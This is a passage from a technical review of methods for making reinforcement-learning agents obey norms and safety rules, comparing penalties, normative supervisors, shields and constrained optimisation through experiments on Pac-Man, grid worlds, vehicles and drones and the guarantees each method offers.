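| Journey | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered | Total violations |
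|---|---|---|---|
| stay near home | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cross only the unavoidable area | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cross both areas | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Staying near home and crossing the unavoidable area have the same total. With discounting, staying would look better, because the missed deadline comes later than the entry into danger. The ranking favors crossing, because it places the deadline norm above the norm against entering danger. AIhub reports that the merchant entered danger once, since it would otherwise have been stuck at the start, and then avoided the other dangerous area, although the route through it had more resources. It therefore broke the lower-ranked norm only as often as the higher-ranked one required.

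If the ranks were reversed, the merchant should stay near home, so the result depends on which norm the owner judges more important. The owner doesn't have to guess the penalty sizes, but deriving them from the ranking takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated when the task changes.

### Testing larger sets of norms

The merchant experiments use two or three norms on small maps, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Nearly all of these experiments come from one group at TU Wien in Vienna. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler describe the existing approaches as mostly suited to modest state spaces. The experiments show that a flat penalty can fail on a contrary-to-duty obligation and that counting or ranking can fix this, but they don't show which method leads to sensible choices when dozens of norms interact.

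A traffic simulator would allow a better test. Researchers could write down 40 real driving rules with their definitions, exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations, and collect a few hundred situations in which a car can't obey all of them. Before any training, driving instructors could judge which violation is least bad in each situation. Researchers could then compare these judgements with the choices of agents that use a supervisor, violation counting, computed penalties or penalties set by hand. To be included, a shield would need a handwritten fallback for deadlocks.

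They should repeat the test with 10, 20 and 40 rules, keeping the old settings fixed as they add rules. If violation counting agreed with the instructors about as often as ranked penalties did, designers could skip the ranking. If its agreement fell as rules were added, ranking would be worth the effort. Agreement should fall most for hand-set penalties if choosing the ratios is as hard as Neufeld expects.

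The simulator should also record how often each car gets into a deadlock in ordinary driving. An agent that plans ahead to avoid deadlocks could be better than one that chooses well in them but gets into them ten times as often. If deadlocks were very rare for every agent, a shield with a few handwritten fallback rules might be enough.

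## Violations, task performance and training cost in experiments

A method that prevents violations may still ruin the agent's task performance, need knowledge that nobody has, or take thousands of hours of computing to tune. Experiments on norms mostly measure violations after training, while experiments on shields mostly measure them during training, so their results are hard to compare directly.

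### Filtering, training or both

Neufeld compared the two uses of the normative supervisor, as a filter on a trained agent and as a source of penalties during training. The game was a miniature Pac-Man with 5 by 3 cells, 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost that moves at random. The highest score without eating the ghost is 599. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more:

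| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| no norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| filter only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| norm-guided training only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| norm-guided training and filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every violation, but Pac-Man lost more than half its games. The agent had learned to play when it could eat the ghost, and the filter kept removing moves that its policy relied on.

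Norm-guided training alone produced a better player, but it still ate the ghost in about one game in seven. Neufeld doesn't explain the remaining violations, but too little training is a likely cause, because this agent stores a separate value for every situation. Pac-Man and the ghost can each be in 15 cells, and each of the 11 food pellets can be present or eaten, so there are up to $15 \times 15 \times 2^{11}$, or about 460,000, situations. In 9,000 short games, the agent must have met many of them rarely or never.

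The combination did best because the filter blocked violations that the agent hadn't learned to avoid, and the agent seldom needed the filter. The agent ate only one ghost, in the case that the filter can't predict, where Pac-Man meets a ghost at the moment he eats a power pellet.

The differences were much smaller in a larger maze with two ghosts. A table of values would have been too big, so the agent estimated each value as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the number of ghosts one step away. After 300 training games, Pac-Man played 1,000 test games under each condition. It ate 1,669 ghosts without norms, 43 with the filter, 34 with norm-guided training and 21 with both. It won 90% to 92% of its games under every condition.

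Neufeld concludes that norm-guided training worked better than the filter in this maze, presumably because the agent learned to avoid getting trapped between two scared ghosts. But counts of this size vary by about six either way between batches of 1,000 games, so the difference between 34 for norm-guided training and 43 for the filter could easily be due to chance. The drop from 43 with the filter alone to 21 with both methods is more convincing.

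Neufeld left the strictly ranked agent out of this test because its Pac-Man stayed in the starting position, where it could not break a norm. Agents in real experiments can therefore avoid violations by doing nothing, like the car in the thought experiment that never leaves its garage.

A last comparison added a permission to eat the blue ghost. The filter applied it at once, and in 1,000 games Pac-Man ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones. The norm-guided agent kept avoiding both, because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts but also 20 orange ones. The filter probably did better on the orange ghost because the permission lets a Pac-Man trapped between the two ghosts eat the blue one without breaking any norm.

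### A single prohibition in deep learning

In their deep-learning experiments, Neufeld and colleagues gave each agent 83 features of the game and trained it with a deep Q-network (DQN) or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Without norms, the DQN agent ate 3.71 ghosts a game. With a penalty for breaking the "vegan" norm, which forbids eating ghosts, it ate 0.0089 a game, or about one every 112 games, and the PPO agent ate about one every 208 games. The penalty lowered the DQN agent's average score from 1,490 to 869, but a vegan Pac-Man can score at most 995 in this maze. The agent's win rate rose from 84% to 93%.

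They compared these agents with two methods that correct an agent's decisions by planning. "Policy fixes", by Adam and Eiter, looks for the smallest change to a trained policy that makes it comply. OFTEN-DEEPRL, by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, builds such corrections into deep reinforcement learning. Both need an abstract model of the game and cover only maintenance obligations.

| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: score |
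|---|---|---|---|---|
| penalties, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| penalties, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

Penalties clearly did better on the vegan norm. On the vegetarian norm, which lets Pac-Man eat the blue ghost, the result is mixed. The PPO agent broke the norm least often, but it left most of the blue ghosts alone, eating 0.73 a game while the DQN agent ate 1.90. Neufeld and colleagues think the choice of features made it harder for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. OFTEN-DEEPRL broke the norm less often than the DQN agent, at a slightly lower score.

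The comparison also favours penalties in that Neufeld and colleagues trained their agents on more steps than Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used in their own experiments with the two planning methods. However, each training step takes considerably longer with the planning methods.

The DQN agent could also learn single norms from shrunken greyscale images of the game. Under the vegan norm, it ate 0.0009 ghosts a game, or about one every 1,100 games. The vegetarian norm was harder to learn, with 0.10 violations a game, because scared ghosts turn very pale shades of blue and orange.

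### Norms that conflict

The "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and it outranks the vegan norm. If Pac-Man is to win, it therefore complies best by eating exactly one ghost. The next table adds two combinations of norms. In the first, Pac-Man must also stop for a turn after eating a ghost. In the second, the vegetarian norm replaces the vegan one, so eating the blue ghost satisfies every norm.

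| Norms | Agent | Games in which it broke "hungry" | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry, vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.093 | 18% |
| hungry, vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.032 | 82% |
| hungry, vegan, stop after eating | DQN | 11.9% | 0.860 | 77% |
| hungry, vegan, stop after eating | PPO | 3.3% | 1.099 | 90% |
| hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 17.3% | 0.206 | 89% |
| hungry, vegetarian | PPO | 4.8% | 0.400 | 86% |

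The PPO agent came close to the ideal on the first pair of norms, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of its games.

The DQN agent broke the hungry norm in 40.6% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9.3%, so it broke neither norm in about half its games. Pac-Man can obey both norms only by never scoring 100 points, and the agent won just 18% of its games, with an average score of 44. Judged only by violations, it would look twice as good as the PPO agent, with 0.50 violations a game against 1.07.

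Both agents learned the contrary-to-duty obligation. The DQN agent always stopped after eating a ghost, and the PPO agent failed to do so about three times in 1,000 games. With the extra norm, the DQN agent also won 77% of its games, up from 18%. There is no obvious reason why another duty would help it win, so the improvement more likely comes from the penalties, which the researchers tuned separately for each set of norms.

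None of these results carried over to images, where training failed because of the delayed penalty. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for not eating any comes only when the score reaches 100.

The ranking of conflicting norms also depends on the base $b$, which sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. For the hungry and vegetarian norms, the researchers also tried a second set of penalties, with which the DQN agent broke the hungry norm in 7.8% of games and ate 0.052 forbidden ghosts a game. The PPO agent in the table broke the hungry norm less often, in 4.8% of games, but ate almost eight times as many forbidden ghosts. With at most two forbidden ghosts a game, the norms contribute the following to each agent's score:

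| Base $b$ | PPO | DQN, second set of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $25 \times 0.952 + 5 \times 0.800 = 27.8$ | $25 \times 0.922 + 5 \times 0.974 = 27.9$ |
| 10 | $100 \times 0.952 + 10 \times 0.800 = 103.2$ | $100 \times 0.922 + 10 \times 0.974 = 102.0$ |

The two agents earn almost the same task reward, so the preference between them depends on the base $b$ and switches at about $b = 6$. The norms don't determine whether 5 or 10 is the right value.

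### The cost of finding the penalties

The 2.5 to 20 million steps that Neufeld and colleagues report for each agent leave out the search for its penalties. With 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and five policies for each combination, a policy that needs 20 million steps costs

$$100 \times 5 \times 20{,}000{,}000 = 10 \text{ billion steps}$$

to tune, which is 500 times the reported figure. The vegan norm, at 2.5 million steps a policy, needed 1.25 billion. The vegetarian and hungry norms on their own needed 5 billion each, and the three combinations with the hungry norm 10 billion each. That makes about 41 billion steps for six sets of norms. At the reported speed of about five hours for 20 million steps, the searches would take roughly 10,300 hours on one processor core, or four and a half days on a machine with 96 cores. The total leaves out the earlier trials that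 set the algorithm and the length of training.

The extra training needed to search for a penalty brought little benefit for the vegan norm. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, and the search produced a penalty of 1,637. But violations and score both levelled off as the penalty rose, so a designer who had guessed a penalty of a few thousand points would probably have done about as well.

Searching for the right penalties is more useful when norms conflict, since too large a penalty on eating ghosts made Pac-Man break the hungry norm. Even then, the search could miss better penalties. With the second set of penalties for the hungry and vegetarian norms, the DQN agent broke both norms less than half as often as with the first, and its score fell by only 3%. A designer who adds a norm or changes the rewards may have to run the search again.

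### Shields against penalties and limits

Under a per-step risk threshold, an agent can take a small risk at every step, so its total risk can grow large. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this by making the remaining risk allowance part of the agent's state. Suppose the agent has a 5% allowance left, and an action leads to place A with 90% probability and to place B otherwise. The agent must divide its allowance between the two, and could assign 1% to A and 41% to B, since $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.41 = 0.05$. It can't assign a place less than the lowest risk achievable from there, which the program computes in advance from a model of the dangers.

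They tested this shield on six small tasks, including grids with bombs or lava and a Pac-Man game with one ghost. Depending on the task, the agent had to keep its chance of ever reaching an unsafe state below 0.1%, 1% or 5%. The baselines included unshielded PPO, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each policy update so that the expected cost stays within its limit.

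The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every task, both during and after training. It also reached nearly the highest possible reward in the four grid tasks. The Lagrangian agent and the one with constrained updates seemed to learn the limit too, but neither found a good policy in every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that such methods converge slowly when the limit is very strict.

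Pranger and Könighofer compared shields with a penalty in two grid games, with five runs for each setting. In one game, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 1 for falling into the lava. Agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

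In the other game, an adversary patrols the grid. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary, partly because of the rewards. An agent loses 1 point for being caught and 0.01 for every step, so, ignoring discounting, a run of more than 100 steps that never reaches the goal can lose more than one that ends in capture. A larger penalty for capture might have worked better, but Pranger and Könighofer didn't test one.

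Shields can also work without a model of how the environment changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies shielding to "options", which are actions that last many steps, such as driving to the next junction. A program of safety rules evaluates each step from sensor readings. The agent learns from these evaluations to estimate the probability that a whole option will end safely, and a rule then multiplies the agent's preference for each option by this probability.

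Suppose the agent is equally inclined to drive past a school, which it estimates to be 2% safe, and to turn left, which it estimates to be 98% safe. The weights are $0.5 \times 0.02$ and $0.5 \times 0.98$, so it drives past the school 2% of the time. But if its policy favours the school route 99% of the time, the weights are $0.99 \times 0.02$ and $0.01 \times 0.98$, and it still takes that route 67% of the time. Unlike a shield that blocks actions, this one can leave an unsafe action likely if the policy strongly favours it.

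Ascari and colleagues tested it in a simulated city where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal. A violation, such as driving into pedestrians or a military zone, ends the run. For the rival agent with a penalty, they tried penalties from 0.1 to 1.0 and kept the best. The other rivals included an agent with a Lagrangian multiplier and one with a shield that looks only one step ahead. On the smaller of two maps, where the agent sometimes repeats its previous move by accident, every method came close to the best return. Over ten runs each, the option shield reduced violations during training by these amounts:

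| Compared with | Safety estimates learned during training | Safety estimates learned beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| penalty in the reward | 79% | 99% |
| Lagrangian multiplier | 80% | 99% |
| one-step shield | 75% | 98% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, since learning the estimates beforehand takes extra experience of the same map.

On the larger map, the agent with a penalty and the one with a one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal reliably. A violation on this map ends the run before the agent can collect its point, so the best policy would comply even if the penalty were zero. The violations in this study are mistakes that agents make while learning, and the study provides no evidence on whether agents break rules when the reward outweighs the penalty.

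### A task that rewards breaking the rule

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) give agents paths to follow that leave the permitted area. A simulated vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of a centre line while following a path that weaves 2.5 metres to either side of it. A drone must stay under a ceiling of 3 metres while following a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres.

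PS2-RL trains an agent in two phases. In the first, the agent learns a backup policy that steers back to a small region known to be safe. In the second, it learns the task while a filter replaces each action with the nearest one from which the backup policy could still recover. The filter needs the equations of motion, which the researchers assume are known exactly.

They trained ten agents with each method and tested each for 1,000 runs. The errors are typical distances from the path, so lower is better:

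| Method | Vehicle: runs without a violation | Vehicle: sideways error (m) | Drone: runs without a violation | Drone: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| high penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| Lagrangian multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| filter, backup designed by hand | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
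| filter, learned backup (PS2-RL) | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

With a low penalty, the vehicle incurred the penalty for leaving its lane in almost every run. With a high penalty, it never left its lane, but its error doubled. The drone with the high penalty exceeded the ceiling in about 10 of 10,000 runs, by at most 4 millimetres, so the penalty worked almost like a hard constraint.

PS2-RL tracked the path as well as the low-penalty vehicle did and committed no violations. Its error of 0.53 metres leaves little room for improvement, because even a vehicle that followed the path perfectly up to the 1.8-metre limit and waited there until the path came back would have an error of about 0.35 metres.

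The backup policy determines how many states the filter accepts as recoverable. Near the ceiling, the hand-designed backup could recover the drone from 35.5% of the relevant states and the learned one from 69.3%. With the hand-designed backup, the drone had to stay further from the ceiling and tracked the loop less than half as accurately as with the learned one.

Yun and colleagues also varied when the filter was present. Without it after training, the drone broke the ceiling in every run. When the filter was added only after training, the drone never broke the ceiling, but its tracking was 41–45% worse than when it had trained with the filter. In the Snake experiments, by contrast, an agent that had trained freely did about as well as the others once it had a shield. The likely reason is that crashing already hurt the snake's score, so free training taught it to avoid most crashes. The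 drone's task rewarded it for flying through the ceiling, so free training led to a policy that the filter then had to keep correcting. An owner can therefore wait until deployment to add the block if the rule and the task agree, but the agent is likely to perform worse if they conflict.

### When a shield speeds up learning

An agent with a shield does not have to learn to avoid fatal moves. Suppose an agent that explores at random has to walk ten steps along a ledge, and one of its four moves at each step leads over the edge. It survives all ten steps with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, so it will rarely reach the other end. A shield that blocks the fatal move lets every attempt continue. This is consistent with the results from the two grid games with lava and an adversary, where the shielded agents quickly earned high rewards.

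The effect occurs only when danger is what keeps the agent from its goal. On Ascari and colleagues' larger map, the agent with a one-step shield was fairly safe but still couldn't find the goal. The goal was in one corner of a 43 by 43 grid, and the long detour to it is hard to discover one step at a time. With options, the agent could find it because a few decisions cover the whole route.

A shield slows learning when the rule blocks an easy route. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' bridge tasks, the quickest way to the goal is straight ahead past the lava, and an unshielded agent found it almost immediately. To keep the risk of falling in below 1%, an agent must instead find a narrow bridge or, in a second version, go all the way round. The shielded agent took much longer to learn this safer route than the unshielded one took to learn the dangerous one. The rule itself causes part of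 this delay, since any agent that obeyed it would have to find the same longer path.

The shield also accounts for part of the slower training. It adds the remaining risk allowance to the agent's state, and the agent must decide how to divide this allowance as well as where to go. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that these larger sets of states and actions may slow learning. Their agent learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO even in the other tasks, though it needed no more than 100,000 steps in any of them.

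### The studies side by side

The next table summarizes the main results. "Prior model" means a description of how the environment can change, excluding the labelling function and the rules.

| Study and task | Method | Violations in training | Violations after training | Task result | Training | Prior model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neufeld, small Pac-Man | filter only | not reported | none in 1,000 games | 47% of games won | 9,000 games | no |
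| | norm-guided training and filter | not reported | 0.001 per game | 86% won | 9,000 games | no |
| Neufeld and colleagues, vegan Pac-Man | penalty, DQN | not reported | 0.009 per game | 93% won | 2.5 million steps, plus 1.25 billion to set the penalty | no |
| | OFTEN-DEEPRL | not reported | 0.06 per game | 89% won | fewer steps, but slower ones | yes |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, grids | shield | within the limit | within the limit | close to the best | up to 100,000 steps | yes, of the dangers |
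| Pranger and Könighofer, lava | shield | few | not reported | high reward early | not reported | yes |
| | penalty of 1 | continuing | not reported | reasonable reward | not reported | no |
| Ascari and colleagues, smaller map | option shield, learned during training | 79% fewer than with a penalty | not reported | close to the best | not reported | no |
| Yun and colleagues, drone | filter with learned backup | not reported | none in 10,000 runs | 0.59 m error | about 13 hours on one graphics processor | yes, exact |
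| | high penalty | not reported | about 10 in 10,000 runs | 1.14 m error | not reported | no |
| Chen and colleagues, new buildings | hard constraint | not applicable | included in the score | 3.9% better score than a tuned penalty | not applicable | yes, of temperatures |

Readers can compare methods only within a study, because the tasks differ between studies. Even the "vegan" agents played in several mazes. With Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues' 2022 filter, Pac-Man ate 0.043 ghosts a game, and the deep-learning agents ate 0.009, but the earlier maze was larger, which makes ghosts easier to avoid. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' study, Pac-Man follows the opposite kind of rule and must keep away from a ghost that can catch it.

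The amount of tuning also differs between experiments. The penalties in the vegan test were tuned over 100 trials, while the lava game used a single penalty value and the drone experiment used two. Penalties did best in the study by researchers who had designed a penalty method, and worst in those by researchers who had designed shields. Results for Lagrangian methods vary with the setting. In Chen and colleagues' building experiments, a Lagrangian penalty caused far less discomfort than a fixed one, but in Yun and colleagues' lane experiment, it kept the vehicle within bounds in only 30% of runs.

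Almost none of the norm experiments report violations during training. A Pac-Man agent that eats one ghost in 112 games after training may have eaten thousands while learning. This gap matters most to anyone who wants a robot to learn in a real warehouse.

No study covered here compares a shield, a normative supervisor and a tuned penalty on the same norms. The 5 by 18 Pac-Man maze would suit this comparison because building a shield for it looks feasible. The maze has roughly 60 open cells, so Pac-Man and two ghosts have about $60^3$, or 216,000, possible arrangements. The power pellets and how long the ghosts stay scared add more states, but a shield can ignore the food. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have already built a shield for a Pac-Man model with more than 100,000 states.

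Researchers could give each method the same total number of steps, including any search for penalties, and count violations from the first step of training. Experiments with the vegan norm would show how much a shield gains by planning ahead where the supervisor gets trapped between two ghosts. Combining the hungry and vegan norms would test whether a shield is useful when the agent cannot win without breaking a norm. Shield researchers have not had to face this problem in tasks where the only rule is to stay alive.

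## What each guarantee rests on

Tests can only show that violations are rare. If a Pac-Man agent eats no ghosts in 1,000 games, the true rate of games with a violation could still be as high as three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A proof can give a stronger guarantee if its assumptions hold, but the proofs for different approaches to norms cover different things. Some cover only the best possible policy, which training may never find. Some cover an average over many runs, and some cover every action the agent takes.

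### Proofs about the best policy

With a fixed penalty $p$ above the threshold $p^*$, the best policy never breaks the norm, provided that some policy can comply. With $J(\pi)$ as the task return and $V(\pi)$ as the expected discounted number of violations,

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'}\,\big[J(\pi') - pV(\pi')\big] \;\Rightarrow\; V(\pi) = 0$$

This puts no bound on violations during training. It also does not cover a trained policy that falls short of the best one, but a similar argument does. Each violation gains the agent at most $p^*$ points and costs it $p$. A policy that scores within $\varepsilon$ points of the best therefore satisfies

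$$V(\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p - p^*}$$

For the merchant on the miniature map, the threshold is 103.14. If training gets within $\varepsilon = 1$ point of the best score, a penalty of 203.14 limits the merchant to 0.01 expected violations. With a penalty of 104, the limit is 1.16, which is no protection. A generous margin above the threshold therefore makes up for imperfect training. But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for a neural network without knowing the best policy, and a larger penalty can make training less accurate.

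A strict ranking needs no threshold. The best policy under the ranking has the fewest expected discounted violations of any policy:

$$V(\pi^*) = \min_{\pi} V(\pi)$$

Neufeld proves this on the condition that an "ethical" policy exists. "Ethical" here means only that no other policy has fewer expected violations, so a finite problem with discounting always has an ethical policy. That policy may break the norm at every step if all the alternatives are at least as bad.

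Training can find such a policy in principle. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a family of algorithms for ranked objectives converges to policies that are best under the ranking. But they prove only eventual convergence, and real training stops earlier. Neufeld's ranked agent, for example, still ate the ghost in about one game in seven.

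### Averages and single runs

The limit in a constrained method, $J_c(\pi) \le d$, applies to the average, so a single run may exceed it many times over.

Without discounting, a limit on the average number of violations per run also limits the share of runs that contain one. If an agent commits at most 0.05 violations per run on average, at most 5% of its runs can contain a violation, because each of those runs adds at least one to the total. With discounting, the 5% bound no longer holds. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts as $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049, so a car that drives through a red light at step 300 of every run would stay within a limit of 0.05. A designer who cares about late violations should count them without discounting, which is possible in tasks that end.

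The limit also holds only for a policy that solves the constrained problem, so the agent may exceed it during training, and so may the final policy. Yun and colleagues note that policies from constrained policy optimisation generally have no formal guarantee, even when they perform well in tests.

### Guarantees for every step

The normative supervisor's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned. Let $C(s)$ be the set of actions that the norms allow in state $s$. Then at every step $t$,

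$$C(s_t) \neq \emptyset \;\Rightarrow\; a_t \in C(s_t)$$

This guarantee holds from the moment the owner switches the supervisor on, including during training. But it covers only the current step and doesn't limit how often the agent reaches a state where $C(s)$ is empty.

Which actions are allowed also depends on the priorities between norms. Neufeld describes a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. The duty to hurry outranks the speed limit, so the prover finds no violation. That seems right when the emergency is outside the parent's control. But the prover also finds no violation when an agent's own earlier choices caused the conflict, and Neufeld suggests that such an agent might deserve a reduced penalty instead of none.

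A classical shield covers whole runs. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, for every run the environment model permits,

$$(L(s_0),a_0)\,(L(s_1),a_1)\,(L(s_2),a_2)\dots \models \varphi$$

Here $L$ is the labelling function, $\varphi$ is the rule, and $\models$ means "satisfies". The result covers training as well as the final policy.

A probabilistic shield with a risk allowance bounds the chance of a violation, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved in 2025. The agent starts with an allowance equal to the limit on that chance, say 0.05. Whatever the agent does, the shield keeps its average allowance at the next step from exceeding its present one, and an unsafe state requires an allowance of 1. If the agent reached unsafe states in more than 5% of runs, its average allowance would exceed 0.05, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%.

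This argument requires an estimate that is never below the lowest risk achievable from each state. The usual method, value iteration, starts at zero and works upwards, so stopping it early underestimates the risk. After ten rounds, for example, it has counted only violations within ten steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also computes an upper bound, which converges down to the true risk, and they build the shield from that bound.

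Yun and colleagues' filter gives the strongest guarantee, that no state in any run is unsafe, even though its backup policy is an unverified neural network. The filter simulates this policy before accepting an action, so a badly trained one makes the filter more restrictive but not less safe. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are exact and deterministic, and that checks are frequent enough that the vehicle can't leave the permitted area between them.

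### When the model is wrong

In the water tank example, a classical shield can fail if its model understates the inflow. The model allows an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, so the shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. If the true inflow is 3 litres per second, the level rises to 96, 99 and then 102 litres in the three seconds the valve must stay open, and the 100-litre tank overflows.

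Alshiekh and colleagues' construction makes this worse. The model rules out a rise of 3 litres in one second, and the construction counts any such observation as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The game then enters a "paradise state", from which the agent cannot lose. The shield allows every action from then on, even though the reading has shown that its model is wrong. A designer could instead use such a reading to raise an alarm or restart the shield with a wider range of inflows.

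A wrong probability causes a less visible failure. Suppose the drone on the windy grid starts in cell 3A and must keep its chance of hitting a building below 5%. Its safest route is north, where it crashes only if two gusts come in a row. If the model puts the chance of a gust at 10%, the risk is 1%, and a shield allows the flight. If the true chance is 30%, the risk is 9%, and nothing in the shield's operation reveals the error.

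### Shields built from samples

To handle uncertain probabilities, the program in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) samples each action many times in a simulator and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome. It then builds the shield as if an opponent could choose the worst probabilities within those intervals.

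For the drone, suppose that gusts are equally likely in every cell and that one move in ten in the sample met a gust. The 95% intervals would be:

| Moves sampled | Gusts | Interval for the chance of a gust | Risk from the plain estimate | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 1% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 1% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 1% | 1.1% |

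With ten samples, the worst case exceeds the 5% limit, so no robust shield exists. With 100, the drone may fly.

A shield built from the plain estimate would let it fly in all three cases, which is dangerous when the sample is small. If the true chance of a gust is 25%, the risk is 6.25%, which is over the limit. But ten sampled moves will include two gusts or fewer about 53% of the time, and the plain estimate of the risk is then 4% or less. A robust shield would never let it fly after only ten samples, because even if they contain no gusts, the interval reaches 31% and the worst-case risk is 9.5%.

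Under the theorem, if all the true probabilities lie within their intervals, every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit during and after training. The designer chooses the confidence level for this condition, which was 95% in the experiments. The guarantee is then 95% confidence that the risk of a violation is within the limit. For 95% confidence in all the intervals at once, each has to be wider than those in the table.

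Samples can't prove that an event never happens, so the designer has to know which transitions are possible or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. Wherever a robust shield could be built, it met the required safety level. Its rewards were lower with few samples and approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as samples increased. Shields built from plain estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest sample sizes were not enough to build a robust shield.

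These tests support the proof only weakly, because each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated over three training runs. An agent that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes gets through 15 of them without a violation 46% of the time. The failures of the plain estimates are more informative, since they appeared even in such small tests.

### Learning the model during training

Trying every action is harmless in a simulator, but a robot without one has to collect its data in the real world. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield while the agent trains. The designer specifies which transitions are possible, and the program estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can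 still stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from gathering the data that would make the shield less cautious. It blocks an untried action because the interval is wide, and the interval stays wide because the agent never tries the action. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and act at random in 5% of steps. When they confined exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

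This exception rules out a guarantee during training. Over 20 steps, an agent has a 64% chance of making at least one random choice that bypasses the shield. The shield is also least useful at the start, when the program has no data and almost every action looks unsafe. The default method of estimating intervals has no statistical guarantee either, though one of the tested alternatives does.

In most environments, the adaptive shield still led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. Agents without a shield generally committed more. After training, the share of runs in which the agent reached an unsafe state, averaged over 100 repetitions, was:

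| Environment | Danger | Unsafe runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| aircraft | another plane that changes altitude at random | 8.3% |
| antlion | slipping towards a predator | 4.5% |
| sinkholes | falling into a hole | 3.6% |
| crossroads | a profitable road with a delayed risk | 0.0% |
| gravity | being dragged into a gravity well | 3.9% |

In the gravity environment, the agent without a shield was unsafe in 99.2% of runs, despite a penalty for violations. The adaptive shield cut this to 3.9%, but the agent's reward was 8.3, compared with 19.9 with a shield that had the true probabilities.

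The aircraft result is above 5% because the shield mostly had to fall back on the least unsafe actions. The other plane's random movements take more data to learn than a fixed obstacle does. Updating the shield more often didn't help, since 12.9% of aircraft runs were unsafe with an update every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000.

The crossroads result depends on the shield's lookahead. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the profitable road and reached an unsafe state in 40.1% of runs. With 100 steps, it always took the safe road. Better probability estimates would not have made up for the shorter lookahead.

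### When the labels are wrong

Labelling errors undermine every approach, but in different ways. Suppose a self-driving car meets 1,000 red lights and its detector misses 50 of them. Running a red light saves time worth 2 points.

When the detector misses a red light, the shield receives the label "no red light" and lets the car drive on. If the car has no other reason to stop, it runs all 50 missed lights, and a trip past ten red lights has a 40% chance of at least one violation. Alshiekh and colleagues' theorem still holds on every trip because it applies to the labels, not the actual lights. A violation counter that uses the same detector would record zero violations.

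A supervisor fails in the same way. Without the fact "red light", the prover can't derive the prohibition, so it leaves the action available.

With a penalty of 100, the outcome depends on the policy's input. If the policy also receives the camera image, and the detector only triggers the penalty, the expected penalty for running a light is 95 points. The policy has no way to predict which lights the detector will miss, so the car learns to stop at all 1,000. If the policy receives only the detector's output, the car runs the same 50 lights as under the shield.

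The penalty loses this advantage if the car's observations show when the detector will fail, as with the sensor that detected nothing at night. Adding a shield to a policy trained with penalties would help only if the policy and the detector fail at different lights.

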